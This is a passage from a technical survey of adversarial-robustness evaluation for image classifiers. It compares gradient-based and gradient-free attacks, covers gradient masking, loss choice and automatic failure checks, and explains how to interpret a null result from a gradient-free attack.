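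Randomised resizing shows why it matters which draws an attack averages over. The defence enlarges a 299-pixel-wide image to a random size below 331 pixels and pads it to 331 at a random position, which gives 12,528 possible patterns. In the tests by Uesato and colleagues at ε = 2/255, the transfer attack averaged predictions over 21 fixed patterns and left 36% accuracy, while the gradient attack drew new patterns throughout and left 1%. The 21 patterns are less than 0.2% of the total, so the transfer attack could easily find perturbations that worked only on them. With EOT and an ε about four times as large, Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0%, even under the ten-out-of-ten standard.

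An attack can smooth a rough loss surface the same way, by adding random noise to the image and averaging the gradients. This works only if the loss is continuous. For example, the derivative of a rounded pixel value is zero almost everywhere, so averaging it still gives zero, however much noise is used, even though the average rounded value rises steadily with the original value. For a loss with jumps, the attack has to use BPDA or estimate the slope from differences in the loss, as SPSA and NES do.

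Reparameterisation is for defences that run a long optimisation loop on the image. If the gradient starts at 1 and halves on every pass through the loop, it becomes exactly zero in 32-bit arithmetic after 150 passes. To avoid this, the attacker finds a differentiable function $h$ whose outputs the loop $g$ leaves unchanged, so that $g(h(z)) = h(z)$ for every $z$. The attack then searches over $z$ and differentiates $f(h(z))$, so it doesn't have to backpropagate through the loop. It still has to keep $h(z)$ within the perturbation budget around the original image.

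Defense-GAN, an MNIST defence, replaces each image with a similar one from a generative network. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial images that the network could itself generate, which a perfect version of the defence would have left unchanged. In practice, the search for a similar image was imprecise and altered these images enough to spoil the attack. BPDA then succeeded on 45% of images, leaving 55% accuracy.

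Sometimes the evaluator can fix the gradient-based attack just by differentiating the complete model being tested. The learned denoiser won a 2017 competition against more than 100 attacks that had no access to it. It kept 75% accuracy under a transfer attack but fell to 0% under PGD on the complete model.

### When the loss is the problem

*Busting the Paper Ballot* tested undefended classifiers that decide whether a bubble on a scanned ballot is filled or blank. Their extreme confidence made gradients vanish. On one filled bubble, a ResNet-20 gave logits of 49.2 and −48.6. The computed probabilities were exactly 1 and 0, so subtracting the correct answer from them left a gradient of zero. For a ResNet-20 trained only on clear bubbles, the gradient was zero at PGD's first step on all 1,000 clear bubbles tested and on 996 of 1,000 ambiguous ones.

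The researchers then ran the step-adjusting PGD variant from AutoAttack with two losses. The rescaled margin loss normally divides the logit margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. A two-class model has no third logit, so they dropped the division, which leaves the plain logit margin. The table gives ResNet-20's accuracies, in percent, on 1,000 bubbles it had classified correctly.

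| Training images | Loss | ε = 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear bubbles only | Cross-entropy | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Clear bubbles only | Logit margin | 100 | 99.5 | 50.0 | 0 |
| Clear and ambiguous bubbles | Cross-entropy | 16.8 | 64.7 | 64.5 | 64.4 |
| Clear and ambiguous bubbles | Logit margin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At ε = 255/255, the attacker can replace a filled bubble with a blank one, so any accuracy above zero is a failure of the attack. The logit margin removed this failure for both networks. The other columns show why the evaluator should test several budgets. At 4/255, results for the two losses agree on the first network, so testing only that budget would miss the failure. On the second network, accuracy under cross-entropy rises with the budget, which is impossible for a thorough attack because every perturbation allowed at 4/255 is also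 allowed at 16/255.

The researchers ran no gradient-free attack, but SPSA on cross-entropy would probably have failed on the same images, since the loss would be the same at both probes. The logit margin would have differed between the probes, so SPSA could have used it. If SPSA on the margin had then beaten PGD on cross-entropy, the cause would have been the choice of loss, and running PGD on the margin would have shown this with a tiny fraction of the computation.

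A margin loss can mislead PGD too. Its gradient is the difference between two gradients, one for the correct class's logit and one for the strongest rival's:

$$\nabla M = \nabla z_y - \nabla z_j$$

If one logit's gradient is much larger than the other's, it determines nearly all the signs and PGD ignores the smaller one. This does no harm if following the larger gradient leads to an error. But if that gradient soon stops helping, PGD may end up in a region where neither logit can be changed much further. Jiang, Ma and colleagues called this problem imbalanced gradients in 2020. Their fix attacks one of the margin's two terms alone at first and then returns to the full margin. Finite differences don't reveal the imbalance, because the gradient of the margin is correct, so the evaluator has to compute the two gradients separately and compare their sizes. SPSA on the same margin would tend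 to follow the same dominant term, so the problem is more likely to show up as a win for Square Attack, which doesn't follow a gradient.

Attacking some defences requires a loss that reflects how they make decisions. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a network that assigns an image to the class whose target vector is closest to the network's output. Optimising that distance directly reduced the network's accuracy to below 0.5% at ε = 0.031. Uesato and colleagues attacked a detector that rejects images a generative model considers improbable. It caught 99.7% of ordinary PGD images while rejecting 1% of natural ones. When they added the image's improbability to the loss, the detector caught none of the resulting adversarial images.

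### Automatic checks

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned several of these tests into six automatic checks. Each one flags a different problem:

- The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error.
- The loss varies sharply around the image.
- PGD passed through an adversarial image but returned one that the model classifies correctly.
- The lowest loss so far was still improving in the last ten steps, by at least 1% of its total range.
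- The image fools the substitute model used for the attack but not the real one.
- The attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation.

For the second check, they draw 100 points from a ball of ℓ2 radius 0.001 around the image and compare their losses $L_i$ with the loss $L_0$ at the image itself:

$$V(x) = \min\left(\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\left|\frac{L_0-L_i}{L_0}\right|,\ 1\right)$$

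A value of 10% or more raises the flag. The first two checks run on ten images before the main attack and take about 1,000 forward passes. In this ball, a pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image typically changes by only 0.005 levels. The check can therefore detect very fine roughness and random outputs, but it would probably miss a ripple that completes a cycle every few levels.

Pintor and colleagues tested the checks on seven published defences whose evaluations they considered flawed, using 100 images for each. The checks flagged all seven original evaluations at least once and flagged neither of two sound evaluations. The table gives accuracies in percent. Its middle columns are for two of AutoAttack's PGD variants, which attacked the undefended model in the case of JPEG.

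| Defence | Original attack | Cross-entropy variant | Rescaled-margin variant | After repairs | Main repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95 | 99 | 0 | 1 | Logits instead of probabilities |
| k-winners-take-all | 67 | 35 | 28 | 9 | Averaging over noise, best image kept, more steps |
| Random input transformations | 32 | 12 | 12 | 0 | Averaging over noise, best image kept, more steps |
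| Diverse ensemble | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 steps instead of 10 |
| Detector by Yu and colleagues | 77 | 3 | 68 | 1 | 100 steps and normalised gradients |
| JPEG compression | 74 | 51 | 70 | 1 | BPDA and high-confidence errors |
| Detector by Sotgiu and colleagues | 75 | 2 | 20 | 3 | More steps and a loss that avoids rejection |

(The text gives the repaired JPEG result as 0.01%, but with 100 images the lowest accuracy above zero is 1%.)

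Neither standard loss is reliable on its own. Cross-entropy failed on distillation and the rescaled margin failed on the detector by Yu and colleagues, though each was a good choice for the other model. On the detector by Sotgiu and colleagues, the scores were often almost equal, which made the divisor in the rescaled margin extremely small.

With the third check, Pintor and colleagues found a coding problem in the PGD implementations of four widely used libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks. All four returned the last image even if an earlier one had been adversarial. On k-winners-take-all, this affected 23% of the images, so keeping the best image would by itself have reduced the measured accuracy from 67% to 44%.

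RobustBench now has its own flag, which warns that an evaluation may be flawed when Square Attack lowers accuracy more than AutoAttack's gradient attacks do. Pintor and colleagues argue that their checks find the same problems without a gradient-free attack, which takes a lot of computation. Their results support this for the kinds of failure the checks were designed to detect, and the checks also suggest a repair. But they also say that an evaluation that raises no flags may still overestimate robustness. A gradient-free attack doesn't depend on a list of known failures, so it can expose one that nobody has described yet. It makes sense to run the automatic checks first, then the gradient-free attack once the evaluation has passed them.

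### Which attack should supply the reported accuracy

One view is that a gradient-free attack is mainly a warning. If it beats the gradient attack, the evaluator should design a new gradient attack for the particular defence and report that attack's result. For example, the designers of thermometer encoding with adversarial training reported 80% accuracy under their white-box attack, but adversarial images made for another network reduced accuracy to 67%. Those images were made without access to the model's gradients, and Athalye and colleagues took their greater success as a sign of shattered gradients. They then used BPDA to reduce accuracy to 30%. Reporting 67% would therefore have overestimated the model's robustness by at least 37 percentage points.

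Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences in 2020, and their results also largely support this view. They kept each attack as close to plain gradient descent as possible, because simple attacks are easier to diagnose, and usually made progress by changing the loss. They insist that this work can't be automated.

However, they say that gradient attacks aren't always the best way to optimise a loss, and they used score-based or decision-based attacks on some losses that were hard to differentiate. k-winners-take-all is the clearest exception. They reduced its accuracy to 0.16% using slopes estimated from the model's outputs, while the repaired attack by Pintor and colleagues left it at 9% and still raised two flags. The networks may have differed, and Pintor and colleagues used 2,000 noisy samples instead of 20,000. If they averaged backpropagated gradients, their attack would also have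 missed the jumps between plateaus. For the Laplacian random-feature classifiers, SPSA gave by far the lowest accuracy in the study that diagnosed the masking, and on eight robust MNIST networks Square Attack beat five gradient attacks.

The reported accuracy should count an image as broken if any valid attack breaks it, whether or not that attack used gradients. Repairing the gradient attack is still worthwhile because the repaired attack usually lowers this accuracy further and takes far less computation than a gradient-free one. Until the evaluator knows why the gradient-free attack won, they should report the accuracy under all attacks combined, with a warning that it may be much too high.

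The images that SPSA broke can also be used to test the repaired gradient attack. If the attack now breaks nearly all of them, and others too, the repair has probably dealt with the cause. If it still misses many, the defence may obscure its gradients in a second way. The attack on the network that drops activations at random needed two repairs, because the network's gradients were random and also exploded when the backward pass divided by numbers close to zero.

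## What it means when the gradient-free attack finds nothing more

When a gradient-free attack breaks no images beyond those that PGD broke, either PGD found nearly every image that has an adversarial perturbation, or both attacks missed the same ones. The result supports the first explanation only if the gradient-free attack would have broken more images had PGD been failing.

### An adversarially trained network in 2018

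Uesato and colleagues obtained a reassuring result on their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Out of every 1,000 images, both attacks broke about 488, PGD alone broke 42, SPSA alone broke 2, and 468 survived both. SPSA used 8,192 directions per step, so a lack of computation is unlikely to explain why it broke so few images that PGD missed. Chance is also unlikely to explain it, because with 2 successes in 1,000 images, the 95% Wilson interval for the share that only SPSA breaks runs from 0.05% to 0.7%.

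The final margins support the same conclusion. On a rough loss surface, PGD should get stuck at higher margins than SPSA on many images, including some that neither attack breaks. Uesato and colleagues found few such images. Any masking would therefore have to hinder SPSA about as much as PGD.

They also had reason to expect this result. They had predicted that the original attacks on JPEG compression, PixelDefend, random resizing and the learned denoiser would fall short because of how these defences were designed, and better attacks confirmed this. They did not suspect adversarial training, which adds no non-differentiable step, but they tested it in case the network had learned to mask its gradients. They also cite work from 2017 on small networks, where PGD was close to the best possible attack. Even so, they call their evidence "far from conclusive".

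A method from ecology shows what one would have to assume to go further. To estimate the size of an animal population, ecologists mark the animals in one catch and count how many of them turn up in a second. If the two catches are independent, the estimated population is

$$\hat N = \frac{n_{\text{PGD}}\; n_{\text{SPSA}}}{n_{\text{both}}}$$

Here the population is the set of images that the model classifies correctly but that have an adversarial perturbation within the budget. Suppose the network misclassified 130 of 1,000 images without any attack, about as many as the network of Mądry and colleagues. Suppose also that, of the other 870, PGD broke 400, SPSA broke 360, and both broke 358. The estimate is 402.2 vulnerable images, and the two attacks together found 402, so they would have missed almost none if they had failed independently.

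The estimate is probably too low, because the two attacks tend to fail on the same images. They minimised the same loss with the same optimiser, and an image is hard for both if its adversarial perturbations occupy a tiny part of the allowed region.

### Why agreement doesn't make the figure tight

Later attacks on a similar network suggest how many images PGD and SPSA may have missed. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) gives an adversarial accuracy of 46% for the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. AutoAttack lowered it to 44.04% in 2020. If the 2018 network's accuracy dropped by a similar amount, about 20 images in 1,000 survived both PGD and SPSA even though adversarial perturbations existed for them.

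The 2019 paper illustrates how much the choice of gradient attack matters. It introduces unsupervised adversarial training (UAT), which trains a network to keep its predictions stable when images are perturbed. Checking whether a perturbation changes the prediction doesn't require the correct label, so UAT can use unlabelled images from the web. UAT raised the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 52.58% to 56.30%.

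Those figures come from MultiTargeted, a gradient attack that aims at each wrong class in turn. It was significantly stronger than a compute-heavy PGD attack with random restarts, which was itself significantly stronger than the 20-step attack used in earlier papers. If the evaluation had stopped at PGD with restarts, its robustness estimate would have been too high, and a gradient-free attack weaker than PGD would not have revealed the error.

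The gap is larger for A3, a defence described in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026). A3 is a small module that rescales a network's internal activations, with a learned mask that determines how strongly it scales each channel. By default, the mask is a smooth function trainable by gradient descent, but the paper also tests a version with a hard threshold. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies, in percent, for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 at 8/255. The middle column gives accuracy under a 30-step version of Carlini and Wagner's attack, which usually minimises a margin loss.

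| Network | PGD, 100 steps | Carlini–Wagner | AutoAttack | PGD minus AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without A3 | 47.51 | 48.19 | 44.28 | 3.23 |
| A3 with hard-threshold mask | 50.10 | 51.28 | 46.83 | 3.27 |
| A3 with default mask | 57.01 | 52.33 | 47.28 | 9.73 |

A3 with its default mask appears to add 9.5 points of robust accuracy under PGD, but it adds only 3.0 under AutoAttack. The default mask beats the hard-threshold version by 6.9 points under PGD and by less than half a point under AutoAttack. Gonçalves and colleagues suggest that the default mask does better because gradient descent can optimise it end to end. The AutoAttack results suggest instead that most of its advantage comes from making adversarial examples harder for PGD to find. PGD's loss function is probably part of the reason, since the Carlini–Wagner attack beat PGD by 4.7 points against A3 with fewer than a third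 as many steps, but was slightly weaker than PGD without A3.

Square Attack alone would have given little sign that PGD overestimated A3's robustness. On the network of Mądry and colleagues, Square Attack broke 79% of the correctly classified images that AutoAttack broke. At the same rate on A3, it would leave about 55% accuracy, two points below the accuracy under PGD, yet AutoAttack found adversarial images that PGD missed for nearly 10% of the test set. A slightly weaker run of Square Attack would have broken fewer images than PGD, and an evaluator might have taken that as a sign of good gradients.

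Gonçalves and colleagues check A3 for obfuscated gradients against three properties based on the guidelines of Athalye and colleagues. Athalye and colleagues list a better result from a gradient-free attack as one warning sign, but its absence would be weak evidence here. The formula for the default mask also includes random noise. If the network draws that noise at test time, Square Attack compares losses from different draws, so its failure is even less informative.

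### When SPSA is too weak to find anything

*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* reports that SPSA was the weaker attack on every kind of model except the Laplacian random-feature classifiers, and takes this to confirm that the other models don't mask their gradients. But SPSA used only 16 random directions per step, or 32 for kernel logistic regression, so its gradient estimates had an expected cosine similarity of 0.14 or 0.20 with the true gradient.

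SPSA missed many adversarial perturbations when tested on a support vector machine (SVM) with a Laplacian kernel. On KMNIST at a budget of 32/255, PGD left 26.91% accuracy and SPSA left 76.26%, so PGD found an adversarial perturbation that SPSA didn't for at least 49% of the test images.

The SVM classified 90.54% of the images correctly without an attack. PGD therefore broke 63.63% of the test set and SPSA broke 14.28%, not counting images that were already misclassified. SPSA broke at most 22% of the images that PGD broke, and that assumes PGD broke every image that SPSA did. The table gives this upper limit for several budgets on two datasets. The other figures are accuracies in percent.

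| ε | Fashion-MNIST: PGD | Fashion-MNIST: SPSA | Most that SPSA could share | KMNIST: PGD | KMNIST: SPSA | Most that SPSA could share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 82.18 | 86.76 | 42% | 87.34 | 89.43 | 35% |
| 8/255 | 69.11 | 82.87 | 34% | 82.89 | 88.32 | 29% |
| 20/255 | 34.76 | 66.61 | 42% | 60.43 | 83.66 | 23% |
| 32/255 | 12.67 | 49.28 | 53% | 26.91 | 76.26 | 22% |
| 55/255 | 0.27 | 26.59 | 71% | 0.91 | 51.21 | 44% |

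A short calculation shows what such an attack can detect. Let $C$ be the accuracy without an attack and $V$ the share of images that are correctly classified but vulnerable. If PGD finds a fraction $a$ of the vulnerable images and SPSA finds a fraction $b$, the measured accuracies are

$$C - aV \quad\text{under PGD}, \qquad C - bV \quad\text{under SPSA}$$

SPSA lowers the model's accuracy more than PGD does only if it breaks a larger share of the vulnerable images. If SPSA breaks 22% of them, PGD can miss three quarters and still look like the stronger attack.

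Suppose masking had halved PGD's success on the KMNIST classifier at 32/255 without affecting SPSA. PGD would have left 58.7% accuracy and SPSA 76.26%. The researchers' criterion would again have indicated no masking, although the true robust accuracy was 26.91% or lower.

The same weak SPSA attack did reveal gradient masking in the Laplacian random-feature classifiers, because PGD was failing almost completely on them. A weak gradient-free attack can therefore detect severe masking, and any adversarial example it finds is valid however few directions it used. If it finds nothing more than PGD did, that is only weak evidence against moderate masking.

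Even with more directions, SPSA would not have been a fully independent check, because all the attacks in the study's image experiments used cross-entropy, including the PGD variant from AutoAttack. If extreme confidence made the cross-entropy flat, PGD and SPSA would both fail. The researchers could have tested for this by running both attacks on the logit margin.

Such a test would be worth running on kernel logistic regression with a Gaussian kernel, which kept 73.4% accuracy on KMNIST at 40/255 without adversarial training, while an adversarially trained convolutional network kept 28.0%. The researchers acknowledge that attacks tuned for neural networks may overestimate the robustness of kernel machines, but think this unlikely because kernel machines should have smooth loss surfaces. That is a better reason to trust PGD on the exact kernel machines than SPSA's failure is, but it doesn't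 rule out a flat cross-entropy, because a flat surface is also smooth.

### Defences that mislead gradient-free attacks

Some defences are designed to make gradient-free attacks fail. They protect models that outsiders can query but not inspect, and they disturb the scores that an attacker receives. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, describe four earlier approaches:

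- adding random noise to the input before classifying it
- adding random noise to the model's output
- multiplying all the logits by a random coefficient
- changing the logits so that the loss slopes the wrong way locally but still follows the original loss overall

Multiplying a model's logits by a random positive coefficient can stop SPSA without changing the model's predictions or its adversarial images, because the largest logit stays the largest. Suppose the margin is 3 and the perturbation typically changes it by 0.04 between the two probes. If each query draws a new coefficient with a standard deviation of 10%, the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.42. That is more than ten times the signal, so the attack needs over 100 times as many directions to estimate the gradient as accurately. With 8,192 directions on CIFAR-10, the expected cosine similarity between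 the estimated and true gradients falls from 0.85 to 0.15.

An attacker can average out random noise by sending more queries. Javeri and colleagues therefore propose a deterministic method, the Gradient Confusion Defense, which gives the same answer every time. Let $\hat y$ be the model's true probabilities and $f$ the gap between the largest and second-largest of them. The defence returns altered probabilities $\tilde y$, whose gap is $\tilde f$. It chooses them to solve

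$$\min_{\tilde y}\ \big\langle \nabla_x f(x),\, \nabla_x \tilde f(x)\big\rangle \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert \hat y - \tilde y\rVert_1 \le \xi$$

with the further condition that the most probable class stays the same. A negative inner product means that the slope the attacker measures points away from the true one. An attack that follows it makes the model more confident in the correct class.

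A two-class model might give the correct class a probability of 0.70, and a small change to the image might lower this to 0.68, so an attacker should keep the change. If the defence returns 0.70 for the original image but 0.72 for the changed one, SPSA estimates a slope with the wrong sign and Square Attack rejects the change. The returned probabilities for the changed image are off by only 0.04 per class, and the predicted label is correct for both images.

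The defence returns the original model's label for every input, so any image that fools the original model also fools the defended one. If the original model has a true robust accuracy of zero, the defended model does too, even if its measured accuracy is 80% under both SPSA and Square Attack.

PGD might not expose the problem either. An evaluator who backpropagates through the whole defended model gets the gradient of the altered loss, which the defence has turned away from the true gradient. PGD and SPSA could then give the same falsely high accuracy. The remedy is to attack the original classifier inside the defence, where PGD works as usual. Every adversarial image it finds also fools the defended model, because the labels are identical. The same remedy works for random logit scaling, but it isn't enough for input noise, which can change the label. In that case, the evaluator has to attack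 the complete model with EOT.

An evaluator who can't remove the defence can instead use a decision-based attack such as RayS, which uses only labels and so gets the same answers with or without the Gradient Confusion Defense. Another option is to make larger changes to the image. The limit on $\lVert \hat y - \tilde y\rVert_1$ means that the defence can shift the probability gap by at most $\xi$ in any one query, and so can shift the difference between two queries by at most $2\xi$. If a change lowers the true gap by more than $2\xi$, the attacker still sees it fall. Early squares in Square Attack may lower it that much, but the small probes of SPSA often won't.

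Javeri and colleagues report that the defence greatly reduced the success of several query attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary images. That is useful against an outsider who sees the scores and has a limited number of queries. Their theoretical argument is weaker than they suggest. They derive an upper limit on the size of the true gradient after a certain number of steps, and show that the defence raises it. This means the theorem guarantees the attacker less progress, but it doesn't prove that the attacker actually makes less progress.

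Randomised defences can have the same effect even if they were not designed to stop queries. An evaluation using only SPSA would have overestimated the robustness of the random self-ensemble tested by Dong and colleagues by at least 55 points.

### Grading a null result

The value of a null result depends on how often the gradient-free attack would succeed if PGD were failing. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model seriously masks its gradients, and that SPSA would almost never beat PGD by much on an unmasked model. If SPSA would expose nine out of ten masked models, a null result lowers the chance of masking from 20% to 2.4%. If it would expose only one in ten, the chance falls only to 18.4%.

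Nobody has measured these detection rates for a representative set of masked models. But an evaluator can measure what share of known adversarial images an attack finds on a model where PGD works. The table gives this share for several published tests, excluding images that the model misclassified without an attack. Most of the percentages are upper limits because the papers report how many images each attack broke, but not which ones. The figure for the 2018 SPSA attack again assumes that the network misclassified 130 of 1,000 images before any attack.

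| Gradient-free attack | Model | Share of the known vulnerable images it found |
|---|---|---|
| NATTACK, 20,000 queries | Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | at most 99% |
| SPSA, 8,192 directions and up to 100 steps | Uesato and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | about 90% |
| Square Attack, 5,000 queries | Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 79% |
| SPSA, 20,000 queries | Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | at most 67% |
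| NES, 20,000 queries | Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | at most 56% |
| SPSA, 16 directions | Laplacian SVM, KMNIST at 32/255 | at most 22% |

The comparison model should be about as hard to attack as the one under evaluation. SPSA needed only 2,048 queries per image to bring an undefended CIFAR-10 network below 5% accuracy. On the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, it used almost ten times as many queries and still did nearly 13 points worse than the gradient attack.

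The control model should also have the same obstacle as the defence. SPSA with a small $\delta$ might find 90% of the vulnerable images on an adversarially trained network with smooth gradients and still fail on a model that rounds its input. For a defence that rounds its input, a good control is an adversarially trained network with the same rounding in front. The evaluator can use BPDA to find adversarial images for this control, then count how many of them SPSA also finds. If SPSA finds most of them, its failure to beat PGD on the real defence is much more informative.

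| Strength of the gradient-free attack | Where it has succeeded | What a null result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Library defaults or a few directions per step | Nowhere | Almost nothing |
| A few thousand queries | Undefended copy | PGD is probably not failing completely |
| Thousands of directions, with δ tuned | Undefended copy with the defence's component | The component doesn't block the attack, but the search may not be thorough |
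| Thousands of directions, with δ tuned | Most of the images that PGD broke on the defended model | PGD probably isn't missing many images that this attack could find |
| Several attacks of different kinds, all with large budgets | A comparable robust model with the same obstacle | Serious masking is unlikely, though all the attacks may still miss some images |
| Any strength, with altered or random scores | Only on models without the alteration | Nothing until the evaluator removes the alteration or averages over the randomness |

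A report of a null result should give the numbers behind it. From "SPSA with 8,192 directions per step broke 2 of the 470 images that survived PGD, and about 90% of those that PGD broke", a reader can judge how thorough the search was and how well the attack worked. A reader can't judge either from "We found no gradient masking", which could also describe an experiment with 16 directions per step.
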